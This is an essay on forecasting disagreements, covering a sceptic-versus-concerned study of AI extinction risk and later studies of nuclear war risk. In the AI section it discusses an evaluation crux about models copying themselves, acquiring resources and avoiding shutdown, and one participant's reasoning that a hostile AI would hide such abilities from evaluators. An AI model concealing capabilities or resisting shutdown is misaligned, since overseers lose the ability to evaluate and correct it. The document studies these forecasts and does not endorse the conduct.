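The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. Before it began, the organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and other material on AI risk. During the project, participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the sceptics attended three question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind.

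At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Both said the sceptics thought that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry was mostly theoretical. Both said the concerned group thought that progress was fast, that nobody knew how to align advanced AI, and that competition would make developers careless. The main difference was that the sceptics credited the concerned group with an argument it rarely used itself, that even a small chance of something so terrible justifies precautions.

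Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence against the idea that the groups had misunderstood each other, "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. The reading was also one-sided, since the organisers describe no equivalent list for the concerned group. But the study is strong evidence that superforecasters' low numbers in the XPT were not due to barely having encountered the arguments. These sceptics had studied them for the equivalent of two working weeks, and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points.

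### Measuring how much an answer would matter

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, their forecasts should move closer together when both assume that a particular event has happened. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for such events. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that took about an hour. All but one close by about 2030.

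Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. The value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects the answer to change their own forecast. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. The organisers' best crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off.

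The calculation is easiest to follow for one pair of people. With 11 people on each side there are 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking for this question were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both names are aliases):

| Forecast | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
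| Evaluators find the three abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Participants gave the first three figures, and the organisers calculated the fourth, because the weighted average of the two conditional forecasts has to equal the original forecast. For Yael, the fourth figure is (0.229 − 0.315 × 0.305) / 0.685 = 0.194.

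The next step is to measure how big a change of mind is. Rosenberg and colleagues use a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When a forecast moves from *q* to *p*, it is

K = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

with logarithms to base 10. This is how much a forecaster's logarithmic score would improve on average by switching from *q* to *p*, if *p* is the right probability. They chose it because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, which a count of percentage points would hide.

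Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% (K = 0.0066) or fall to 19.4% (K = 0.0016). VOI weights each change by its probability:

VOI = 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.0032

This number is hard to interpret alone, so the organisers compare it with the most Yael could learn from any question, which is the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For a forecast of 22.9%, that maximum is 0.234, so the crux is worth about 1.35% of it. Blake's VOI is about 0.0000007, or roughly 0.01% of Blake's maximum, because Blake's forecast would barely change whatever the evaluators found.

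A question can also have no value. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data page, the sceptic Eve gave a 3% chance of AI catastrophe and a 15% chance that AI would play a leading role in the costliest cyberattacks by 2030, along with a deadly or injurious security breach. Eve's forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3% if this happened, so the question's value of information is zero.

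For VOD, the size of a disagreement is K from one person's forecast to the other's plus K in the opposite direction, which simplifies to

D = (p − q) · log(odds of p / odds of q)

Blake and Yael are 0.493 apart now. They would be 0.696 apart if evaluators found the three abilities and 0.401 apart if they did not. To average these figures, the calculation needs one probability for the finding, and the pair gave two. The organisers combine them by taking the geometric mean of the odds:

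√(0.15/0.85 × 0.315/0.685) = 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2%

The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 ≈ 0.466. Subtracting this from 0.493 gives a VOD of about 0.026, a fall of 5.3% (5.35% in the published figures).

In percentage points, the same weights give an expected gap of 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today's 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48. They seem to have taken 5.35% off 22.7, but 5.35% is the fall in *D*, not in the percentage-point gap. The error makes the crux look slightly better than it is.

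### Why the best question settles so little

How much the gap between Yael and Blake is expected to narrow depends on whose probability of the alarming result one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the average gap after the question closes is still 22.7 points, because people who forecast consistently cannot expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. With Blake's 15%, the gap shrinks to 20.9 points, because Blake expects the evaluators to find nothing and Yael to become less worried. Measured in percentage points, a question like this counts as convergent mainly because the sceptic thinks the alarming result is less likely than the concerned person does.

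For the same reason, Blake and Yael would move closer together if evaluators did not find the three abilities, but they would end up 30 points apart if evaluators did.

The sceptics' low forecasts also limit how much any question can be expected to shift their views. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. Nobody forecast what they would believe if several surprising things happened together, so the 5% applies to one question and is a poor guide to how much they might learn over the whole decade.

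Some evidence suggests that participants underestimated how much their forecasts would change. The concerned group's median fell by five points in two months, and half of those who lowered their forecasts credited political attention to AI. Yet when asked about particular policies, members of the group often expected their forecasts to change little. Their answers could also be unstable. The group's median forecast of the risk if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030 was 37% when members spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The hour-long forecasts ranged from 6% to 90%.

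Some of the largest changes would go in unexpected directions. Ume, a concerned participant, would drop from 60% to 3% if evaluators found the three abilities. Ume reasoned that a hostile system clever enough to have them would hide them, so a system that displayed them would probably be friendly. Kim, a sceptic, would rise from 0.02% to 5%, close to Ume's new forecast, because a self-copying AI that nobody can track down seemed dangerous even if most AI systems were safe.

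The same thing happened with economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in one year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every concerned participant gave a higher chance than any sceptic did. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Vincent, who was concerned, put the risk at 60% with fast growth and 14% without, reasoning that AI able to transform the economy could also do great harm. Stella, also concerned, put it at 1% with fast growth and about 20% without. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she reasoned that fast growth would mean people had learned to control AI.

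Observing the event would not settle the argument between Vincent and Stella, because each would treat it as confirming a causal story they already held. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why They Disagree*, which uses language models to break speakers' arguments in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate claims. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about current facts.

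### Similar risks on very different schedules

The two groups gave similar answers to some long-range questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics therefore did not base their low estimates on a belief that AI would stall.

The organisers also asked about a group of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of at least half the human population, or a fall in well-being so severe that the typical country would rate its life below 4 out of 10 (the figure was about 5.7 in 2020–2022). The groups gave a similar total, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, but expected the trouble at different times:

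| A bad outcome occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

(The rows are medians of separate answers, so the columns do not add up to 100%.)

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic expected this by 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics explained the delay by pointing to self-driving cars, where the last few difficult situations have taken far longer to handle than the rest, and by arguing that taking over would require capable robots as well as clever software. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's median of 4%, that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because it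 cost too much or governments prevented it.

The groups also expected different kinds of harm. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would use AI before 2100 to make life miserable for most of humanity, for instance through a surveillance state, which was twice the concerned group's figure. The concerned group gave a 12% chance of deliberate extinction by AI itself, and the sceptics gave about 0.02%. For extinction caused by humans misusing AI, the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%. So the groups disagreed most about whether AI systems would come to have goals that lead them to kill everyone. The concerned group, reasoning about power much as Carlsmith did, expected most sufficiently capable systems to develop such goals. The sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no reason to think them much more likely than harmless ones.

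The two sides' agreement about the next thousand years deserves less weight than their agreement on powerful AI, because nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead and the total combines extinction with outcomes that people could recover from. Still, it shows that many sceptics were worried about AI. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance called for the same policy response, since both were far too high.

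### Theory, demonstrations and base rates

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the dispute was about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps, and several said they would be more worried if AI did something dangerous. Blake said in a call that "reality usually overwhelms theory" when the two meet, unless the theory rests on mathematics or something similar. Blake's examples of well-argued fears that came to little included the predictions of mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and the Y2K computer bug. Like the XPT's sceptics, Blake used a base rate to judge the people making predictions.

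Concerned participants thought base rates were of little use here. Pascal argued that they would not help much if AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year, and Wesley preferred to argue about the details because different reference classes led to such different estimates. When concerned participants did use a past record, it was often the extinction of other species after humans arrived.

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity will die out within a century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people will stay safe alongside machines much cleverer than they are. In Bayesian terms, the two groups had different priors, so each asked the other for strong evidence and thought its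 own view needed none.

The forecasts support this account fairly well. Both groups gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem would accept a theoretical solution to it. This would cut the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's. If evaluators found the three dangerous abilities, however, the sceptics' median would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

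The sceptics seem to have worried mainly about dangerous behaviour outside the laboratory. One question asked whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models, in different fields, adopting the power-seeking subgoals that the theory predicts. The answer had no value to the median person in either group. Ume thought such examples would be easy to produce, and Gus, a sceptic, said they would only make people less willing to let AI act on its own. Even two escalating disasters caused by AI, the second with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, would raise the median sceptic's estimate only to 1.3%, which is lower than the final forecast of anyone in the concerned group.

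Distrusting long arguments is reasonable, but it should apply to both sides. Koçak and colleagues analysed arguments about AI made on Fridman's podcast and counted an average of 5.85 premises behind pessimistic conclusions and 5.47 behind optimistic ones. Few of the guests were professional forecasters, but the figures suggest that confidence in a safe outcome also depends on a chain of claims. The sceptics' account requires that AI advances slowly, warning signs appear in time and governments respond well.

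### Trust in one's own side

Among the questions that closed by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This table gives the median VOI of six questions as a share of what an oracle would be worth:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0% | 2.43% |
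| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Two major powers formally declare war and fight for a year | under 0.01% | 2.04% |
| Careful thinkers mostly accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |

The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if the superforecasters changed their minds, and the median concerned participant would go down to 6% if the alignment researchers did. But seven of the nine sceptics who considered the alignment researchers said a change of mind by those researchers would not affect their own forecasts. Gus said that these researchers think very differently, and that if they could not persuade Gus now, there was little reason to follow them later. This question was the most divisive and would widen the gap for the median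 pair by an expected 10%.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant to copy their friends. People probably reason that something important must have happened if someone whose judgment they trust changes their mind, whereas someone whose judgment they distrust could have done so for a bad reason.

The comparison is not quite fair, however, because one question asks about superforecasters becoming more worried, which would challenge a sceptic's view, while the other asks about alignment researchers moving closer to that view by becoming less worried. A sceptic's forecast of 0.1% could not fall much in response. A question in which alignment researchers became much more worried would better test whether sceptics trust them, but the organisers did not ask one. The concerned group's interest in its own peers is clearer, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that this result held when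 they repeatedly resampled the 11 participants to allow for chance. The superforecaster question ranked above each of the sceptics' other questions in only about three-quarters of the resamples, and the organisers had to discard four sets of answers to it because the probabilities were inconsistent.

Trusting one's peers also makes it harder for evidence to spread between groups. If each group watches only its own members, a discovery has to persuade some superforecasters directly before it can persuade the rest.

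### Where the 2030 questions stand in late 2026

The question on mathematics is probably settled. It was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a simple-looking puzzle about sequences of whole numbers), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The answer will be yes only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that someone found the key pieces of the proof by prompting an AI system.

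The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10%. They also expected to learn nothing about the danger from it, and the question had a VOI of zero for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would widen the gap between the median pair by an expected 1.6%. That figure averages over both possible answers, and on the group medians it was "no" that would have left the two sides further apart:

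| AI solves one of the problems by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.12% | 20% |
| No | 0.10% | 23.75% |

A yes should therefore leave the groups slightly closer than a no would have. But these were ten-minute forecasts, and a small difference between medians may not reflect what anyone did after the proof appeared.

The question about dangerous abilities is harder to judge. AI systems can now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two models had broken into a hardened simulated company network without help. Skills like these would help a system acquire resources or copy itself, but the question requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, either in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it.

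The question's wording can be read in different ways. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked whether avoiding deactivation means keeping spare copies running on several commercial cloud services, or breaking into secure private computing centres, which would be much harder. Some sceptics who thought a yes fairly likely expected it to result from a generous reading of the criteria. Eve thought that safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model technically met them. Ume thought a yes unlikely because evaluators would be too worried to run a realistic test on a model that might pass.

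If evaluators reach that conclusion by 2030, the medians imply that the sceptics' estimate will rise to about 1% and the concerned group's will stay at about 25%. The concerned group's estimate would then be 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times, but the gap in percentage points would hardly change.

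## Nuclear weapons

The XPT's groups disagreed more about nuclear war than about asteroids, on which they nearly agreed, but less than about AI, on which they differed most. Specialists know a good deal about how a nuclear war could start. Engineers know what the weapons do, governments publish parts of their plans for using them, and historians have studied several crises in detail. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nobody has seen what two nuclear-armed states do after the first explosion.

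### Stability or luck

The XPT's forecasters disagreed about which events to count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most put the base rate of a nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Some excluded the 1945 bombings because they thought the Second World War was too unusual to be a guide. One team noted that these choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

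The years without a nuclear attack also include several near misses. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

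These incidents can look like evidence of stability, because each time the people who could have started a war looked for a reason not to, or they can look like luck. In the discussion under *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (Scoblic, 2022), one reader points out that Yeltsin's alarm came when relations with the West were warm, and doubts that Vladimir Putin would have waited as long during a confrontation. The XPT's teams divided in the same way, and those with higher forecasts gave more weight to the near misses and to the mistakes leaders had made leading up to them.

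In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked 34 people to rate nuclear deterrence on a scale from extremely fragile to extremely robust, and to say how often the superpowers had come very close to nuclear war. The more fragile people thought deterrence was, the more close calls they counted (a correlation of 0.79) and the more likely they thought nuclear war was over the next hundred years (0.77). People's view of deterrence probably affects which incidents they count as close calls, so the list of close calls isn't neutral evidence. Specialists on nuclear proliferation were no more likely than the others to see deterrence as fragile or as robust. Their average rating was 4.8 out of 9, compared with 4.7 for everyone else.

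Some forecasters try to turn near misses into a probability. One reply to Scoblic starts from a list of 16 close calls in the 69 years to 2022. Laplace's rule gives 17/71, or 24%, for the chance of a close call in any one year, and 1/18, or 5.6%, for the chance that a close call ends in a nuclear detonation. These multiply to 1.3% a year (the reply gets 1.4% because of a small error). Applying Laplace's rule only to the 69 years without nuclear use gives 1/71, which is also 1.4%. The close calls barely change the estimate because a longer list raises their estimated frequency but lowers the estimated danger of each one, since none of them led to war.

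A forecaster can learn from the near misses only by judging from the details how close each one came to nuclear war. If all 16 had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world had a 19% chance of avoiding one. If each had a 1% chance, the world had an 85% chance. The absence of nuclear war is therefore between four and five times as likely under the lower estimate, which is too small a difference to persuade someone with good reasons to think the world was lucky.

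In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), 13 forecasters with strong records counted two serious false alarms in 50 years, a rate of 4% a year, and put the chance of a full-scale war between Russia and the United States in 2022 at 0.35%. They thought a false alarm or accident was the most likely way for such a war to begin. Together, the figures imply that a false alarm has at most a 9% chance of ending in full-scale war. The 4% comes from the historical record, but the 9% has to come from an account of how leaders behave when warning systems show incoming missiles.

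### The 2024 study

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison of the two groups on this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with Open Nuclear Network, a programme of PAX sapiens. In spring 2024, 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among specialists, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public.

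The organisers chose the specialists more carefully than the XPT's organisers had. Each specialist needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The organisers also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree, which should have reduced the tendency for only worried people to sign up. Most of the specialists still came from universities and think tanks, and very few came from Russia, China or the Koreas.

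The two groups' forecasts overlapped more than the medians suggest, since a quarter of the specialists gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Both medians are also well below the roughly 21% chance that Laplace's rule gives for the next 21 years, based on 79 years without such a disaster. The superforecasters therefore relied on more than the count of years without a disaster to reach 1%. Like most of the specialists, they thought that something about nuclear weapons makes a large war much less likely than the short record alone can show.

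Williams and colleagues sorted the written reasons by the size of the forecast, not by group. People with high forecasts mentioned tension between Russia and NATO, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, new military technology, the collapse of arms control agreements and the danger of misunderstandings. People with low forecasts pointed out that nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945, and argued that leaders are mostly rational and know a nuclear attack would lead to their own destruction. They also thought that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities.

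The organisers did report the groups' answers separately for a set of possible events before 2030. For each event, participants gave its probability and said how their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe would change if it happened. The table shows the medians, with the change as a multiple of the original forecast.

| Event before 2030 | Chance, specialists | Chance, superforecasters | Change in risk, specialists | Change in risk, superforecasters |
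|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 0.5% | ×4 | ×6.7 |
| Nuclear launch by a state that wrongly thinks it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | ×3 | ×3 |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | 0.05% | ×1 | ×1 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills 500 | 5% | 1.8% | ×3.1 | ×2.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | ×2.3 | ×1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills 500 | 20% | 6.5% | ×1.4 | ×1 |
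| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | ×1.5 | ×1.2 |
| Another new state acquires them | 1% | 5% | ×1.3 | ×1.2 |

Specialists and superforecasters mostly agreed on which events would be dangerous and roughly how dangerous they would be. They disagreed more about how likely the events were, especially accidents and false alarms, which specialists thought were 13 to 20 times as likely as superforecasters did. Specialists may know of more ways for warning systems to fail. They may also think about those failures so often that they overestimate how likely they are. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

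The events would not bring the groups into agreement. Multiplying each group's median by its multiple gives forecasts of about 20% for the specialists and about 7% for the superforecasters after a deliberate nuclear attack. The gap would shrink from fivefold to threefold, so some of the disagreement must be about what happens after the first weapon explodes.

Both groups also judged six policies. Williams and colleagues asked them to consider only a policy's own effects, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries. Both groups rated the same two policies highest. One was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median specialist thought would cut the risk by 25% and the median superforecaster by 15%. The other was for each government to search its own systems for ways that a fault or false alarm could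 lead to a launch, with estimated cuts of 20% and 10% respectively. The specialists estimated that all six policies together would cut the risk by half, and the superforecasters estimated 42%.

The percentages are similar, but the expected benefits are very different. The median specialist expected the six policies to lower the risk by 2 percentage points, and the median superforecaster by 0.3 points. The groups would give a government much the same advice about which nuclear policy to try first, but different advice about how much to spend on nuclear risk compared with other dangers. Neither group thought the policies were likely to be adopted. The specialists gave the communications network a 15% chance, rising to 25% if a charity had $500 million to promote it, and the superforecasters gave it a 10% chance, rising to 18%.

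### More weapons or more use

In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the 13 nuclear specialists gave 8%. For human extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, the figures were 0.074% and 0.55%.

Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives the implied chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about 2% for the superforecasters and 7% for the specialists. The groups differed by a factor of 2 on the probability of a catastrophe and by a factor of 3.7 on the probability that it would then cause extinction. For AI, the larger difference was over whether a catastrophe would happen.

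The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the disagreement about nuclear weapons to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Nobody has tested the climate models, which rely partly on volcanic eruptions as a stand-in for burning cities. Some forecasters also distrusted the research because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control. Although nuclear weapons are well studied, forecasters can't check this causal argument, and the generalists were again less willing than the specialists to rely on it.

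The superforecasters' answers in the two studies do not fit together well. In 2022 they gave a 1.83% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 their median was only 1% for 10 million deaths by 2045, although a smaller disaster must be at least as likely as a larger one over the same period. The five extra years and a different set of forecasters could each explain part of the gap, as could the timing of the XPT, which ended in October 2022, when fear of a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine was high. A difference of a percentage point between groups is hard to interpret when superforecasters' estimates can differ by nearly as much between studies.

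On the XPT's shorter-range questions, the institute found that superforecasters expected more proliferation and less conflict than the specialists did. The median superforecaster expected 12,900 nuclear warheads in 2030 and 11 nuclear-armed countries in 2050, while the specialists expected 10,390 warheads and 10 countries. The specialists gave a 6.6% chance that some country would use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power or its ally by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 2.7%.

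This is very weak evidence on its own, because only one nuclear specialist answered the question on warheads, three answered the one on countries, and four or five answered the one on use. But the 2024 study, with 110 specialists, found something similar. Superforecasters gave a higher chance than specialists that Iran or another new country would acquire nuclear weapons, and a lower chance of nearly every kind of fighting and detonation. A forecaster who relied on base rates would lean in the same direction, since new countries have acquired nuclear weapons every decade or two but nobody has used one in war for eight decades.

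### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

On proliferation, at least, there is a long record to consult. The last of Tetlock's 1988 and 1997 forecasts about new nuclear powers came due in 2022. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession, war or negotiation, and nine of them happened within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues scored both sets with the one-outcome version of the Brier score, on which 1 is the worst possible result:

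| Forecast | Base rate | "Nothing changes" | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

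Specialists on proliferation only tied with the base rate at five years, when almost nothing had happened. Their error was a third of the base rate's at ten years and half at 25 years, and they beat non-specialists at every horizon. Specialists on borders also beat the base rate, but did no better than non-specialists.

For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, the proliferation specialists had put the chance at 72% on average and the non-specialists at 52%. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. This is evidence against the idea that specialists always exaggerate the dangers they study.

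Nuclear weapons also provide an example of a mechanistic argument that worked. In 1997 one specialist wrote that many states could build a bomb but faced strong pressure not to. The exceptions, the specialist wrote, were India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might capture most of this reasoning: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its survival is in danger, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, attacks or aid could make it stop. Unlike the argument about AI takeover, this reasoning concerns conditions that are at least partly visible from outside and a process that several countries had already been through.

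The study was very small. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Their scale had steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all the answers were zero, and only three countries went nuclear. The non-specialists were well-educated people from other fields who had not been selected for accuracy. The results show that knowledge of proliferation helped, but not that these specialists would have beaten superforecasters.

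The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war itself. The specialists put the chance of nuclear use in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, lower than the non-specialists' 13% and 18%. The later studies, in which specialists worried more, used a different comparison group, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In 2024 the specialists' median fell between the public's 10% and the superforecasters' 1%.

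No nuclear war broke out before 2007, so the specialists scored better, with an average error of 0.01 against the generalists' 0.06. If one had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Proliferation forecasts can be checked against dozens of outcomes, some yes and some no, but the outcome for nuclear war has been no every year, so the lowest forecast always scores best.

### London and Ukraine in 2022

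After Russia invaded Ukraine, some people in London wondered whether to leave. Between 6 and 10 March 2022, eight forecasters with strong records, five of them from the Samotsvety group, estimated a 24 in a million chance that a Londoner would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. They did not recommend leaving (Samotsvety, 2022).

The Carnegie Endowment reports that the individual forecasts behind that figure ranged from 0.02% down to 0.000000005%, a spread of nearly seven orders of magnitude. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest before combining the rest. Including them cuts the combined estimate almost eightfold, from 24 in a million to 3.1 in a million. The forecasters were all generalists with good records, so differences between specialists and generalists can't explain the disagreement.

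Scoblic, a researcher on nuclear policy at the think tank New America who had worked in the US Senate on approving the New START arms treaty, published a rival estimate on 26 March. He used nearly the same steps:

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London is hit, if they do | 18% | 65% |
| A well-informed Londoner fails to get out in time | 25% | 70% |
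| A person still there dies | 78% | 78% |
| All four | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's total is about 15 times higher. The groups were fairly close on whether a nuclear exchange would begin. Their largest single difference, a factor of 3.6, was over whether it would spread to London. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether a nuclear war can stay limited, and Scoblic thought 18% was far too confident. He noted that Russian doctrine includes strikes on political centres, and that both sides have a reason to fire first if they fear losing their weapons on the ground. He quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said the command's annual war exercise "ends the same way every time", with global nuclear war.

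Scoblic also questioned the starting point. Samotsvety had begun with Luisa Rodríguez's earlier estimate of a 0.38% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. The forecasters thought this was too high, partly because of new ways to calm a crisis since the Cold War. Their example was the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. Scoblic thought the risk had grown because most of the arms control treaties between the two countries had collapsed, so he raised the estimate to 0.65%.

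Two of the Samotsvety forecasters replied that their readers would leave London early, which explained a threefold difference. They added that combining Rodríguez's sources properly would lower her figure to 0.13%, which explained another factor of 1.5 to 3. Scoblic accepted that both points had some merit. Together they reduce the gap to between two- and threefold, but they don't affect the argument about escalation.

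The forecasters said that total ignorance need not mean 50%. With four possible outcomes (an accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, and wider escalation), it would mean 25% for each. Scoblic answered that one could equally list several more kinds of containment, which would lower the figure for wider escalation further. This is the reference class problem again, since the result of this seemingly neutral method depends on who draws up the list of outcomes.

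The forecasters said Scoblic's higher figure did not trouble them much. They expected specialists to be more pessimistic, so they took it as a good sign that his review came within range of their own estimates. Allowing for a known bias is reasonable, but if generalists discount every high estimate because it comes from a specialist, specialists can never convince them that a risk is high. Some specialists refuse to give a figure. Scoblic quotes James Acton, who has studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years and says he can't estimate even the order of magnitude.

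By October the war was going badly for Russia. The *Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022* gave a 16% chance of a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine within a year, but only about a 0.02% chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in the next one to three months. If the 16% was spread evenly over the year, these figures imply that fewer than one in a hundred nuclear strikes in Ukraine would quickly lead to one on London.

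The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance of Putin ordering the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians left the city in November before they were surrounded, so nobody can score that forecast. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using nuclear weapons. If that campaign helped prevent a strike, the high estimate may look wrong because officials acted on it.

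### Climbing the ladder

The Carnegie Endowment then tested whether the disagreement over London was typical. In 2024 it held three one-day workshops with 36 people, including expert forecasters, nuclear policy specialists and specialists on particular countries. One workshop dealt with North Korea, one with Russia and one with China. At each, participants read four scenarios set in 2029, each starting with a crisis that had killed 25 people. They then estimated the chance that the crisis would climb from each of these levels to the next:

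1. the initial crisis
2. 100 more deaths
3. the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
4. the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
5. the United States uses one
6. the adversary strikes a US state

Participants could also add jumps that skipped levels. They discussed how each step might happen, but did not tell one another their numbers.

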